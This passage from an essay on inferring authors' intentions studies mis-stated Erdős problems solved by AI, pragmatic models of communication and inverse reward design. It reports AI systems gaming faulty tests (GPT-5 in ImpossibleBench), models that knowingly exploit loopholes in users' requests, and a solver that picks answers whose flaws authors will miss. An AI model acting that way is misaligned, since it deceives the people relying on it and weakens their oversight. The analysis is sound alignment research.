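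Both counterexamples lead to the same verdict, that the conjecture is false. Someone who saw only the verdict would have had no reason to suspect anything. Alexeev noticed because he was trying to reproduce a particular argument and got a different one. He later formalised the 1994 proof with the missing hypothesis added.

### When the author changed the question

Problem 124 is harder to judge because Erdős published more than one version of it. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different entries from a list of all the powers of some chosen bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The bases must be chosen so that subtracting 1 from each and adding the reciprocals of the results gives at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is exactly 1 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6).

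A great deal depends on whether the list includes the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If it does, the list for these bases begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and a short argument settles the question:

1. Take any entry x. For each base d, the powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Add these totals over all the bases. By the condition on the bases, the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1.
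3. So if the earlier entries can make every number up to their own total S, then x is at most S + 1, and including x makes every number up to S + x reachable.
4. Repeating this for each entry in turn reaches every whole number.

If the list leaves out the 1s, it begins 3, 4, 7, and the argument fails immediately. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li conjectured this harder form in 1996, with the extra condition that the bases have no factor in common. Their general conjecture appears to be still open. Erdős restated the problem in two collections published in 1997, with altered hypotheses that allow the easy argument.

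The website listed the later version. One Friday night in November 2025, Alexeev picked several open problems and left Aristotle running overnight, and in the morning he had a proof of problem 124. The Lean statement contained another fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, but this was harmless because, as *Formal Conjectures* notes, Aristotle's proof never used it.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn opened in 2025, Bloom discussed whether Aristotle had solved the problem that Erdős meant. He thought it possible that Erdős knew the easy argument, had the harder problem in mind and miswrote it. But Bloom called this pure speculation and pointed to weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which would be strange if its four authors had known it. Perhaps they had all missed it, and Erdős did want the answer to the question he wrote in 1997.

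On the first account, Aristotle's proof is outside the intended set, and on the second it is exactly what Erdős asked for. Because nobody can ask him which he meant, even a charitable solver with every surviving paper could only have estimated how likely each account was.

The fault in problem 75 is clearer but was much harder to detect. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) but also meets a condition on its finite parts. For every ε > 0, each part with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them, as long as n is large enough.

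Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, although every part with n points needs at most about log log n + 3. Points of the same colour have no lines between them, so the most common colour in a part gives a set of at least n/(log log n + 3) points with no lines between them. For large n this is more than n^(1−ε). The proof is correct, and the question it answers is not trivial.

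But Erdős meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the theorem that Aletheia used sets no such limit. The difference is clearest in a stronger version of the problem, which asks for a fixed fraction of the n points. Another internal model at Google DeepMind answered that version with a graph that has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is always more than ℵ₁.

The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself left out the condition, though he included it in a 1982 paper and in another paper from 1995. Comparing the statement with its source would not have revealed the error, and the answer was not easy enough to raise suspicion. Feng and colleagues learned of the error only when they consulted outside experts. A solver might have caught it by comparing Erdős's papers with each other, which requires access to the papers but no particular insight into Erdős.

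Erdős was not especially consistent about such details. Problem 918 asks for a very large graph in which every part with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀, the infinity of the whole numbers. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes the "at most", written as a symbol, but a 1969 paper by Erdős omits it. Without it, the chromatic number of every such part must be exactly ℵ₀. The problem is then trivial if a part may leave out lines as well as points, because a part with no lines needs only one colour, so no graph can meet the requirement.

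### A question that needed limits first

Mathematicians had to agree on how to interpret problem 728 before they could say whether a machine had answered it. This is the factorial problem with the missing upper limit, in which a!·b! must divide n!·k!, where k is the gap a + b − n. For instance, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give a gap of 2, and the condition holds because 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

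The trivial answer a = b = n is one of a family of solutions with a = n. In all of them the gap is b and both products are n!·b!, so the gap can be as large as you like. A question about the size of the gap is therefore trivial unless the problem statement rules out such families.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but the website's wording was vague, so it was unclear whether Erdős had intended that version. After discussion, participants in the site's forum chose a version and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the chosen version. Its answer was yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on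 6 January.

In the theorem, a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any ε between 0 and 1/2. For any two positive constants C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples whose gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Erdős had shown in 1968 that if a!·b! divides n! alone, the gap can't be more than some constant multiple of log n. A mathematician could therefore work out from the surrounding results that log n was a natural scale for the question, even if the statement was vague.

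The proof also took more work than the one-line answer to the literal statement. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the requirement becomes that the binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. So m must produce plenty of carries for every small prime, and none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail either condition and shows that, for large M, at least one value satisfies both.

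At least two changes could repair the statement. One keeps a and b below (1 − ε)n, and the other puts an upper bound on the gap, as *Formal Conjectures* now does. The final theorem satisfies both, so nobody had to choose between them. This is a useful way to handle ambiguity, but it works only when a solver is strong enough to prove a result that covers all the likely readings.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

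In September 2026 a related question arose about a much more famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving any one of four alternatives in an official statement by the mathematician Charles Fefferman. Alternatives A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. C and D state that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

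OpenAI proved C and D. Its proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Lean version used the statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical adaptations. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had a great deal of help from AI, released a proof of breakdown with no outside force. (Credit for the method behind the September result is in dispute.)

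Many mathematicians cared most about a fluid with no external force, so the result with a force may have looked to them like an answer to an easier question. Problem 124 was similar, but here Fefferman had allowed a force in the statement, and he welcomed OpenAI's result. The statement therefore had no gap, and the proof belongs to the intended set even if many in the field had hoped for more.

A solver that added "with no outside force" to be helpful would have been wrong about what the author, Fefferman, wanted, though it might have been right about what the field wanted. It would have passed over an answer that Fefferman was glad to have and looked for one that arrived two months later. Charitable solving therefore requires deciding whose wishes count. That decision can matter less if the report of a result specifies which case was solved. OpenAI announced a result about the forced equations,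 so anyone who cared only about the unforced case could tell that it was still open.

The November proof satisfied everyone on this point. It showed a breakdown without any force, which also meets the official statement as literally written, because that statement allows the force to be zero. As with problem 728, a stronger theorem removed the need to choose a reading.

### Knowledge of people was not enough

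None of these systems was designed to lack a model of people. Aletheia is built on a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and it very likely contains much information about how mathematicians write and what they leave out. It could presumably have inferred that a problem open for decades was unlikely to have a two-line answer. Yet it returned 50 correct answers to questions that Erdős probably did not mean to ask, and its verifier, which relies on the same kind of model, accepted all of them.

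So a system with an author model is a charitable solver only if it also uses that model to choose a reading. Aletheia's cycle of writing, checking and revising seems to have been aimed mainly at producing a correct proof. Some systems may need only a change of instructions. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests nearly ended its exploits on one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, and a similar instruction might have helped Aletheia. Missing information was a separate problem, because trying to read charitably would not have shown Aletheia which kind of convolution was intended on Bloom's site.

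Systems that work in Lean had much the same trouble. Aristotle had it with problems 480, 56 and 124, and Alexeev reports that counterexamples from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, have often led people to change the statements of Erdős problems. Aristotle sometimes works under conditions close to a literal solver's. For problem 488, Alexeev gave it only the formal statement, and it disproved the conjecture without further help. But Aristotle can also read informal mathematics, so it is not a human-blind AI either.

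These results fairly strongly support the premise that capable solvers use gaps, at least where the intended problem is very hard. They are much weaker evidence on whether a solver needs an author model to fill those gaps. Testing that would require comparing systems with and without an author model on the same flawed statements, and making sure that the systems with one were trying to find the intended reading. The Erdős results do weaken one argument against human-blind AI. If a system with extensive knowledge of people answers the wrong question this often, a system without that knowledge may lose less than expected, unless developers can get the first system to use what it knows.

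## How a solver infers what the author meant

A mathematician who finds a two-line answer to one of Erdős's problems will usually suspect an error in the problem statement. Erdős probably did not mean to ask a trivial question, and he sometimes left out a condition. A solver that knows these facts about Erdős, which are not in the problem statement, can use them to estimate what he meant.

### Charity as a calculation

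Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the form of the estimate:

P(intention | specification) ∝ P(intention) × P(specification | intention).

The left side is the probability that the author has a particular intention, given the specification they wrote. The first factor on the right, the *prior*, is how common that intention is among authors before anyone reads the specification. The second, the *likelihood*, is the chance that an author with that intention would write exactly this specification. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A solver multiplies the two factors for each candidate intention and scales the results so they add up to 1.

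Philosophers of language had described both factors without the arithmetic. Paul Grice's *cooperative principle* concerns the likelihood. Grice held that people in conversation try to say what the purpose of the exchange requires, and that listeners rely on this. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* lists requirements that include being truthful, being relevant and giving neither less nor more information than the exchange needs. A listener can therefore learn from what a speaker leaves out. If an engineer reports that some of the beams passed inspection, you conclude that others failed, because the engineer would have said so if all of them had passed.

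The *principle of charity*, which W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson defended, has more to do with the prior. They argued that an interpreter should prefer an interpretation on which the speaker is mostly right and reasonable. For a request, this means preferring an intention that a sensible person might have, which is rarely to get an empty list.

In the list task, the principle of charity gives a solver a reason to think the author wanted their own items back, but Grice's principle gives a reason to doubt it, because it implies that an author who wanted that would have mentioned it.

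### Why a careful reader may be less charitable

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's idea into a model that people now call *Rational Speech Acts*. It has three steps:

1. A *literal listener* knows only what the words mean and treats every meaning that fits them as equally likely.
2. A *speaker* has one meaning in mind and chooses among the available statements. The chance of choosing a statement is proportional to the chance that the literal listener would recover the right meaning from it.
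3. A *pragmatic listener* hears the statement and uses Bayes' rule to work out which meaning would have led the speaker to choose it.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on games with simple shapes. For example, the shapes might be a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say one word. For the word "blue", the literal listener gives the two blue shapes a probability of 0.5 each. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that shape, while no single word fits only the blue square. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Frank and Goodman asked 206 people to play the speaker and 263 to play the listener, and used the answers of another 276 to estimate the prior. The model's predictions were close to what people did.

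The same steps apply to the list task. Suppose the author is equally likely to want *any ordered list* or *the input in order*. The author can write a short statement ("return a list in non-decreasing order"), which fits both intentions, or a full one that adds the permutation condition and fits only the second.

| | Short statement | Full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability for "the input in order" | 0.5 | 1 |
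| Chance that an author who wants any ordered list writes it | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that an author who wants the input in order writes it | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability for "the input in order" | 0.25 | 1 |

The third row follows from the first. An author who wants the input in order has a 0.5 probability of being understood with the short statement and a probability of 1 with the full one, so they choose the full one twice as often and the short one 1/3 of the time. For the last row, the pragmatic listener compares that 1/3 with 1, which gives 1/3 divided by 4/3, or 0.25.

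A listener who thinks about the author is less inclined to supply a missing condition than one who thinks only about the words, because a careful author who wanted the condition would usually have stated it. This reasoning is right for careful authors, but specifications have gaps largely because authors are not careful.

We can add carelessness to the model. Let *f* be the chance that an author who wants the input in order forgets that the permutation condition needs stating and writes the short statement without considering the longer one. Such an author then writes the short statement with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)/3 instead of 1/3. The table shows the pragmatic listener's probability that the author wants the input in order, for several priors.

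| Authors who want the input in order (the prior) | None forget | Half forget | All forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 98.5% | 99% |

Forgetfulness raises the figure, but never above the prior, because authors who want any ordered list always write the short statement here, and authors who want more can write it at most as often. If everyone forgets, the solver learns nothing from the omission, and its estimate is the prior. The effort of writing has a similar effect. If the extra clause is tedious enough to halve an author's inclination to write it, the 25% in the first cell becomes 33%.

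Other evidence can raise the estimate above the prior. The author of the list task supplied an input, (3, 1, 2), which someone who would accept any ordered list had little reason to include. If only one in ten people who would accept any ordered list supplied an input, while everyone who wanted their input sorted did, the odds would rise tenfold and the probability would go from 25% to 77%. This is Grice's principle again, since people don't usually provide information that has no use.

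Every number that changed the estimate described people: how often they want sorting, how often they forget a clause, and how rarely they attach a pointless input. In this setting, charitable solving depends on knowing what people usually want and how they err. The right formula would not help a solver that had the wrong numbers. If it assumed equal priors and no chance of forgetting, it would conclude that the author is probably content with an empty list.

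A solver sometimes doesn't need to infer which reading the author meant. An author who wants any ordered list will also accept (1, 2, 3), so that answer is safe however likely each reading is. The inference matters when no answer satisfies both readings, as when one author wants (1, 3, 3) from the input (3, 1, 3) and another wants each number only once.

### Programs from a few examples

Treating omissions as deliberate works better when the author chooses carefully. *Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, often just a few examples of inputs and outputs. With Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature, for example, a user who types "G" next to "Gordon Freeman" gets a program that extracts first initials, and Excel can run it on the rest of the column.

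An example can fit many programs that the user did not intend. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, consider a user who wants "Richard Feynman" to become "Mr Feynman". A program that prints "Mr Feynman" for every name satisfies the example. Designers can discourage this by penalising programs that print fixed text, but one system with such a penalty took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

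Pu and colleagues used the Rational Speech Acts model instead of a hand-made penalty. Their literal listener gives equal probability to every program that fits the examples. Their speaker gives examples one at a time, favouring those that would most help the literal listener find the intended program. The pragmatic synthesizer ranks each program by how likely the speaker would be to give the observed examples if that program were the intended one.

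They work through a case small enough to check by hand. The user wants to describe an unbroken segment of filled cells in a row of four, which allows ten possible segments. If the user marks the second and third cells as filled, four segments fit, and the literal listener gives each of them 25%. The pragmatic listener gives 31% to the segment that fills only those two cells, and 28%, 21% and 19% to the longer ones. The lead is narrow, but it is enough for a synthesizer that always offers its best guess to offer the right segment.

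Pu and colleagues then tested the method with people. Participants had to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to reproduce patterns of coloured symbols on a seven-by-seven grid, with 17,976 possible patterns. They placed symbols one at a time, and the robot showed its latest guess after each. The 48 participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% of them found it easier to work with. Several said that it could work out the size of a pattern from its corners. With the literal robot, some had to mark the empty cells around the pattern as well.

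The synthesizer had learned nothing from records of human behaviour. Its whole author model was the assumption that users choose informative examples. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fill gaps with very little knowledge of people, but the setting was helpful in ways that most formal tasks are not. Participants knew that they had to communicate with few symbols, and they could see at once when the robot had misunderstood. The space of programs was also small enough for a computer to list in full. (To reduce the cost of the calculation, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, worked out a ranking of programs in advance.)

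### An author who never thought of the case

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, deal with a quite different author, one who wrote a specification for familiar circumstances and did not imagine any others. Their specification is a *reward function*, a formula that scores what a robot does. A robot normally treats this formula as the definition of its task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in the context of the *training environment*, the surroundings the designer had in mind. The method goes as follows:

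1. List possible *true* rewards, meaning the scores that the designer might really care about.
2. For each one, work out how well the robot would do by that standard if it followed the *written* reward in the training environment. The better it would do, compared with other rewards the designer could have written, the more likely a designer with that true reward was to write this one.
3. Use Bayes' rule to get a probability for each true reward.
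4. In the new environment, draw a sample of true rewards according to those probabilities, and choose the route that does best under whichever of them is worst for it.

The test world is a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass, and the training map contains only target, dirt and grass cells. The new map is 5% lava. The written reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

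Suppose the true score for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The training map had no lava, so all three values would have produced the same behaviour there, and a designer would have been equally likely to write the same reward in each case. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava, and each value keeps its prior probability of one third. The solver is also left with the prior in the last column of the forgetting table, where everyone forgets the clause.

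The average of the three scores is 0, so a robot that maximised its average score would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average ignores all the uncertainty that the inference has uncovered. The robot avoids the lava because of step 4, since lava might be worth −10. That step is a rule about caution and contains no knowledge of the designer. It also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

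In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the training map. On the new map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could go to the lava, whereas inverse reward design led it to a target on which both sensors agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still reduced the number of runs that touched lava. It did less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot could account for any uncertainty about it.

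All of these designers were simulated, and their written rewards were chosen at random or fixed in advance. The experiments therefore show that the inference works if designers err in the way the method assumes, but not that real designers do.

The idea carries over to formal tasks fairly directly. One version of the list specification, for example, gave the right answer for the input (3, 1, 1) and a wrong one for (3, 3, 1). A solver that knew the author had tested only the first input could infer that adding the permutation condition would not have changed the result there. It would then have reason to be cautious about the second input, where the condition does change the result. The solver needs to know what the author tested and to assume that the author was reasonably competent at testing. This is a much smaller model of the author than a theory of what people want from lists. But it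 shows only where the specification is unreliable, and the solver needs another source for the missing condition.

### Mistaking one kind of author for another

Rational Speech Acts and inverse reward design treat a condition missing from a task differently. Rational Speech Acts assumes a careful author, so the omission is evidence that the author did not want the condition. Inverse reward design allows for an author who never thought of the case, and whose omission is therefore no evidence of what they wanted. A solver rarely knows whether the author considered the case.

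Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They studied robots that learn an objective by watching a person. A *literal human* just does the task well, and a *pedagogic human* acts so as to teach. Each robot assumes one kind of person. (Their "literal robot" is not a literal solver in the sense used so far, because it does try to infer what the person wants. It merely assumes that the person is not trying to teach it.)

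In their example, a robot must learn whether it may cross the grass. A literal human who does not mind the grass is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human who does not mind it always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement and the priors are equal, a robot that assumes a literal human gives a probability of two thirds that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes a pedagogic human is certain of it, because a teacher who did not mind the grass would have walked on it. That certainty is mistaken if the person was literal and chose the pavement for no reason. A solver makes the same mistake when it assumes that the author deliberately left out a clause that was only forgotten.

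Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic human
2. literal robot, pedagogic human
3. literal robot, literal human
4. pedagogic robot, literal human

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as the pedagogic human with the literal robot. The pedagogic human is by definition at least as good for the literal robot as the literal human is, so the second pair does at least as well as the literal human with the literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so this third pair does at least as well as the literal human with the pedagogic robot. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher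 for a literal person. This does not mean that robots should always assume a literal person, because the pedagogic robot will do better overall if nearly everyone teaches well.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly, giving eight possible objectives. In one condition, participants simply played. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who were simply playing. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, and even did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

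Part of the reason was that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of people would not necessarily fix this. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted the demonstrations far better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan also construct a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring the objective. Its predictions are better for an action that already reveals the objective, but worse for an ambiguous action, where accuracy would have helped the inference. Similarly, a solver that is excellent at predicting how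 authors write may be poor at inferring what they meant.

These findings seem to conflict with the user study by Pu and colleagues, where assuming an informative author helped a lot. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. The people working with the grid robots saw each misunderstanding immediately and adjusted, so they may have become the informative authors that the synthesizer was designed for. The people in Milli and Dragan's data got no such feedback. Someone who hands over a formal specification and waits for a result is more like the second group. It therefore seems safer to infer little from what such an author omits and to rely more on the prior, which makes the source of the prior more important.

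### Understanding the request and not complying

The discussion so far has assumed that the solver wants to do what the author meant and only has to work out what that was. But people often know what someone meant and do something else. For example, a child who is told "You need to do some reading" might read one sentence.

Psychologists who study this behaviour define a *loophole* by what the person knows. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) describes people who understand the intended meaning and choose to act on a different one. A child who misunderstood would not be using a loophole, and neither is a simple search program that returns an empty list, because it never inferred the intended meaning.

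Loopholes are common in ordinary life. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past, typically starting at five or six, peaking at seven or eight, and tapering off at nine or ten. Children start at about the age when they get better at reasoning about what other people think and mean. *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, also found that loophole use starts at five to six.

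People usually use a loophole because it gets them in less trouble than refusing would. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate from 0 to 3 how much trouble a child would be in, and the ratings were about 0.65 points lower for loopholes than for open disobedience. The adults also expected parents to find loopholes funnier. But according to *Skirting the Sacred*, people judge a loophole as harshly as a refusal when the matter is moral.

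*Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) opens with a case from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a column of marching workers. The cavalry formed a line across the road, then kept their horses still while the workers ducked under them. In the paper's experiments, people predicted loopholes most when the two sides' goals conflicted and refusing would have bad consequences.

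Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman sketch how a computational model of this might work. The listener first uses Rational Speech Acts to infer what the speaker wants, then plans an action and estimates how good the result would be for themselves. If the result looks poor, the listener reconsiders the other possible interpretations, weighting them by how useful they would be. The first stage is the same calculation that a charitable solver performs, but the listener uses its result differently.

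### Language models that take the loophole

A language model can do this too. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects of a given kind as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. A model could exploit the loophole by handing over exactly one. They separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

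Eleven of the 14 models answered that question correctly every time. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, still gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so whether it had ten objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or valuable, although a person with 10,000 paper clips would presumably give more. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but most of the other models gave more than one object.

Another test used a card game with rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings depending on how you group the conditions. In one example, a card earned 10 points if it was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet held a heart on a black background with the letter H. It first worked out that the card earned 10 points, then looked for a reading that would give 90 and used that one instead. To check that models weren't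 just always favoring one grouping, Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a version in which the two payoffs were swapped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its reading to suit the payoff more than any other model, but far from every time. A parallel test on tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less tax.

The models in the experiment were told to keep as many objects as possible, so a model that gave away one pencil was doing what whoever wrote that instruction wanted. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, a charitable solver has to know whose wishes count. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows that a system can pass a test of knowing what the user meant and then act on another reading, which is hard to explain as a failure of understanding.

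### The genie that knows but does not care

Writers on AI safety argued for the same separation before there were language models to test. They said that a machine can know what its owner wants without trying to bring it about, because its goals depend on how its designers built or trained it, and an accurate picture of the world does not alter them. This answers a natural objection to stories about disastrous wishes, which is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would realise that its owner did not want to be rescued from a fire by an explosion. The machine would realise this, but the knowledge alone would not change what it tried to do.

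Telling a system to do what its owner means works only if the system already acts on what people mean when they instruct it. Designers therefore have to build in that disposition first, and they can't rely on the finished system's understanding to do it.

This argument concerns only what intelligence guarantees, so it leaves open what training can achieve. Modern language models have some disposition to follow instructions as people intend them, which is presumably why one added sentence made GPT-5 almost stop exploiting faulty tests on one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. But GPT-5 did so only after the sentence was added, so the disposition can be weak when there is an easier way to succeed. Aletheia's 50 correct answers to questions Erdős probably did not intend are consistent with this, although nobody has shown that Aletheia had identified the questions he did intend.

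In the list task, suppose a solver is 97% sure that the author wants the input in order, but its training rewarded only passing the checker with as little computation as possible. It will return the empty list. Even if it were 99.9% sure, it would give the same answer, because it does not use its estimate of the author's intention to choose what to return.

Such a solver may also be more dangerous than one that knows nothing about the author. A solver that doesn't model people returns an unintended answer only because it was easy to find, so the fault may be obvious, as with an empty list. A solver that knows what the author expected could choose, from all the answers that pass, one whose fault the author is unlikely to notice. Children do something similar when they use a loophole and hope to pass off a deliberate misreading as an honest mistake. This matters for the case against human-blind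 AI, because a model of the author brings the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant describe as soon as the system has it, but helps only if the system also acts on what it knows.

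## Whether filling gaps needs the kind of human model that was ruled out

The risk of giving a solver an author model depends on what the model contains. The case against human-blind AI claims that a charitable solver needs an author model and that having one defeats the purpose of blindness. But the term is broad, and the two claims are most plausible for different kinds of author model. For example, a note that "log" means the natural logarithm in number theory is an author model, because it is information about how authors write. A solver may well need that note, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone manipulate a mathematician. The argument works only if the information that fills the gaps is also the information that makes a system dangerous.

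### From conventions to psychology

Author models range from a page of definitions to a detailed understanding of a person. The table gives five points in that range.

| What the solver holds | A gap it could fill | What it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of conventions | Which kind of convolution a problem means | Almost nothing |
| A ranking of what people usually want | Whether a sorted list should keep the input's items | A rough idea of what most people approve of |
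| A model of how authors write and err | Whether an author left out a condition on purpose | An idea of what people overlook, including when they check answers |
| A model of one person's beliefs | Which version of problem 124 Erdős meant | The ability to fit an answer to that person's judgement |
| A psychology good enough to persuade or deceive | What an author would decide they wanted after seeing a result | The ability to manipulate |

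A list of conventions could run to thousands of pages and still contain nothing about what a reader is likely to believe or miss, so the amount of information alone does not determine the danger.

A useful way to compare these cases is to ask, as Kumar and Garrabrant do in *Thoughts on Human Models*, what would happen if a bug reversed the sign of a system's objective. A solver using a ranking of sorting programs would return the program people want least, which would be useless but probably easy to notice. If it instead had a detailed model of what one person cares about, it would aim for whatever that person would most hate.

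Kumar and Garrabrant nevertheless advise against modelling people only moderately well. They write that designers should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, then either do it very well or not do it at all. A solver with a half-good model of people might indeed guess poorly at what they want and still have some ability to mislead them. But this advice treats knowledge of people as a single quantity, when a solver could know a great deal about what people want from a sorting program and nothing else about them.

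### A ranking computed in advance

The best evidence that a very small author model can be enough comes from program synthesis. Suppose a user gives the example 123-7890 and wants a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of strings. A pattern that matches every string fits the example but doesn't help someone looking for phone numbers. A synthesizer that uses Rational Speech Acts avoids this answer by reasoning about why the user chose the example, but this is slow. Its running time grows with the number of possible examples and with the square of the number of programs, so ten times as many programs take a hundred times as long.

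In their later work, Pu and colleagues did this reasoning once, in advance, and kept only the result:

1. Go through all the programs. For each one, a simulated user picks the examples that would best convey it, one at a time.
2. After each example, run the full calculation and record how the pragmatic synthesizer ranks the programs that still fit.
3. Merge the recorded rankings into a single ranking of every program. One method starts with a random order, repeatedly draws two programs from a recorded ranking, and swaps them if the overall order disagrees. It stops when the rate of swaps levels off. Another method trains small neural networks to give preferred programs higher scores.
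4. When a real user gives examples, find programs that fit them and return the one that is highest in the ranking.

The last step does not involve the simulated user. The synthesizer that people use makes no inference about why anyone chose an example, and building it required no data from people.

If the user gives only one example, the ranking matches the full calculation exactly. A small case from the paper, with four patterns and four strings, shows why. The literal listener divides probability equally among the patterns that match a string. Three patterns match 001, so each gets 1/3. A pattern's score is 1 divided by the sum of its shares across all the strings.

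| Pattern | Strings it matches | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two 0s, then one or more 1s | 001 | 1/3 | 3 |
| a single 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| one or more 0s, then a single 1 | 01, 001 | 5/6 | 1.2 |
| one or more 0s, then any number of 1s | 0, 00, 01, 001 | 7/3 | 0.43 |

Three of the four patterns match the string 001, and their scores are 3, 1.2 and 0.43. Dividing each score by the sum of the three gives the pragmatic listener's probabilities of 65%, 26% and 9%. The same four pattern scores also give the listener's probabilities for every other string.

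This works because every round of Rational Speech Acts only rescales the rows and columns of a table that has one row per example and one column per program. The result always has the form

P(program | example) = fit × *r*(example) × *c*(program),

where "fit" is 1 if the program fits the example and 0 if it does not. For a given example, *r* is the same for every program. The order of the programs that fit therefore depends only on *c*, which does not involve the example. Pu and colleagues prove this for any number of rounds of reasoning, and it still holds if some programs are more common than others to begin with.

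With several examples, the proof no longer applies. One program may rank above another after one set of examples and below it after a different set, and no single list can reproduce both orders.

To test how much this matters, Pu and colleagues asked eight people from their own institution to each convey four regular expressions, out of 3,500, by giving example strings. The full calculation would have been too slow to use live. The synthesizer with the ranking found the right expression 94% of the time, and a literal synthesizer found it 66% of the time, which works out to 30 and 21 of 32 attempts.

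They also replayed recorded sessions from two earlier studies, where they could run the full calculation for comparison. The table shows how often each synthesizer found the intended program.

| Recorded sessions | Literal | Full calculation | Ranking from swaps | Ranking from neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, people using a literal robot | 64% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Grid patterns, people using a pragmatic robot | 15% | 92% | 50% | 87% |
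| Regular expressions, people using a literal robot | 28% | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| Regular expressions, people using a pragmatic robot | 13% | 82% | 68% | 28% |

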